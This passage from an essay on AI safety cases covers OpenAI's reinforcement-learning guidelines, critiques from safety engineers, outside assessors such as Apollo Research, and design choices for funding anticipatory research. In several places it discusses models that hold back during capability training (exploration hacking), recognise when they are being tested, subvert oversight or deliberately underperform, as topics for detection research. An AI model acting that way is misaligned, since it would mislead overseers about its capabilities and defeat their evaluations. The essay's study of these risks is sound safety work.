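Even then, a gap deserves a researcher's time only if the researcher has some chance of filling it and nobody else is about to. Whether the result would be useful if the rest of the argument failed also matters. Suppose a safety case needs four claims, and researchers have an even chance of establishing each one in time. If those chances are independent, the whole argument has a 1 in 16 chance of being ready. Work that is useful only as part of the finished argument is then a poor choice. Exploration hacking is a better topic because developers also use reinforcement learning to find out what dangerous things a model can do,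 and a model that held back during that training would look safer than it was.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training its own models. On 29 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover how a model is later used, inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

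Under the guidelines, developers should contain and monitor models and avoid rewarding them for cheating. Some of these requirements would create demand for research. For instance, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds. Researchers would have to work out how to measure that recognition when the model does not always write it down, and where to set the thresholds.

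The guidelines also provide for written dissents, a list of remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thinks full adoption would be an enormous improvement but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues likewise distinguish a safety case from a checklist of good practices.

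OpenAI says in its account of 18 November that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases. If so, missing evidence now delays releases, which gives OpenAI the kind of reason to fund research that an aircraft maker has. The company also says it is developing better ways to measure monitorability and studying what affects it. But OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, so the pressure lasts only as long as its management wants it to.

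### Objections from safety engineers and AI researchers

Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted too few of the techniques those industries use, and that the justification fails without them.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases focus on deployment and neglect the rest of a system's life. It also applies to the way Hilton and others divide the work into separate pieces, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the division can hide how an early decision affects a later one. For example, a company might choose a design that performs better but makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. A safety case about the finished model would start after that choice, too late for research on the trade-off to influence it.

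The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism, since most of its evidence is about the system's training, which continues during deployment. But it takes the pre-trained model as given, so it creates no demand for research on whether different data or a different design would have made a dishonest system less likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies could produce convincing safety cases in the time available. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks that the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson has a similar worry about the judgement of engineers who set out to show that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

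Biased judgement is a more serious problem for release decisions than for research planning, because a company that needs a finished safety case before it can sell a product has a strong reason to explain away bad results. The debate sketch states that nobody could make a strong argument from it today, so its authors have little reason to explain them away.

The doubt about time is harder to answer. If very capable systems arrive before researchers can fill the main gaps, partial measures that reduce risk on their own deserve more money than parts of a safety case that nobody will complete. Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases, has written about countermeasures to exploration hacking, and the sketch cites him, so he reached the same question without needing a safety case.

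Research that no current safety argument relies on may also lose its funding, as research on reactor operators did. A safety case about one agent in a sealed data centre gives little reason to study how a thousand agents might organise themselves, which turned out to matter in the attack on Hugging Face. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues leave some room for unknown dangers by including a separate claim, supported by expert advice, that the developer has identified all the relevant ways the system could fail. But experts can endorse such a claim without looking for anything new. Mowshowitz has a similar concern about OpenAI's guidelines, because a list of remaining risks can only include the ones that somebody has thought of.

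### Four design choices

Experience in the older industries suggests four ways to reduce these problems.

| Design choice | Precedent | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check developers' claims | The NRC's own calculations of reactor accidents | Proposed, and under way on a small scale |
| Funders protect a share of the money for anticipatory research | The 1986 review of the NRC's research | Inference from the nuclear history |
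| Strict limits apply until evidence justifies relaxing them | The pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K | Proposed by OpenAI; stating in advance what evidence would relax them is an inference |
| Researchers learn early whether a method will count | The long wait for guidance on formal proof | OpenAI has proposed shared definitions of good evidence; early rulings on methods are an inference |

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight, whether demanding tests elicit this behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.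 A bad result on any of these would point directly to a research question.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz argues the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

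Outside reviewers also have to keep checking after a company responds to their findings. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law could make such checks less dependent on companies' goodwill, and OpenAI has backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

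A protected share for anticipatory research could be fairly small. A fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, for example, would be £5.4 million. The choice of projects matters more than the size of the share. If the people who write safety cases also choose these projects, they will probably fund work on gaps they already know about, so somebody else should choose.

The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November could change as safeguards improved, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This makes them close to the approach that reactor regulators took in 1973. But the proposal leaves open what part governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

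A limit encourages research most when developers know what evidence would get it relaxed. In the debate sketch, the agent is kept offline and the data centre is reset after each session. If a rule imposed those restrictions but allowed longer sessions in return for a good exploration guarantee, a company that wanted longer sessions would have a reason to pay for research into that guarantee.

OpenAI has also proposed international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Researchers would then know what to aim for. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not automatically create any licensing or approval requirement, so a company might not need the evidence they define.

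A standards body could go further and rule on a method before any developer depends on it. For a new test meant to detect models that deliberately underperform, the body could prepare 20 models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to train it to underperform, and accept the test only if it classified all 20 correctly. Random guessing would pass about once in a million times. Passing would not prove that the test works on a model that learned to underperform without being trained to, so the body might at first accept the test only for low-stakes uses and say what further evidence it wanted.
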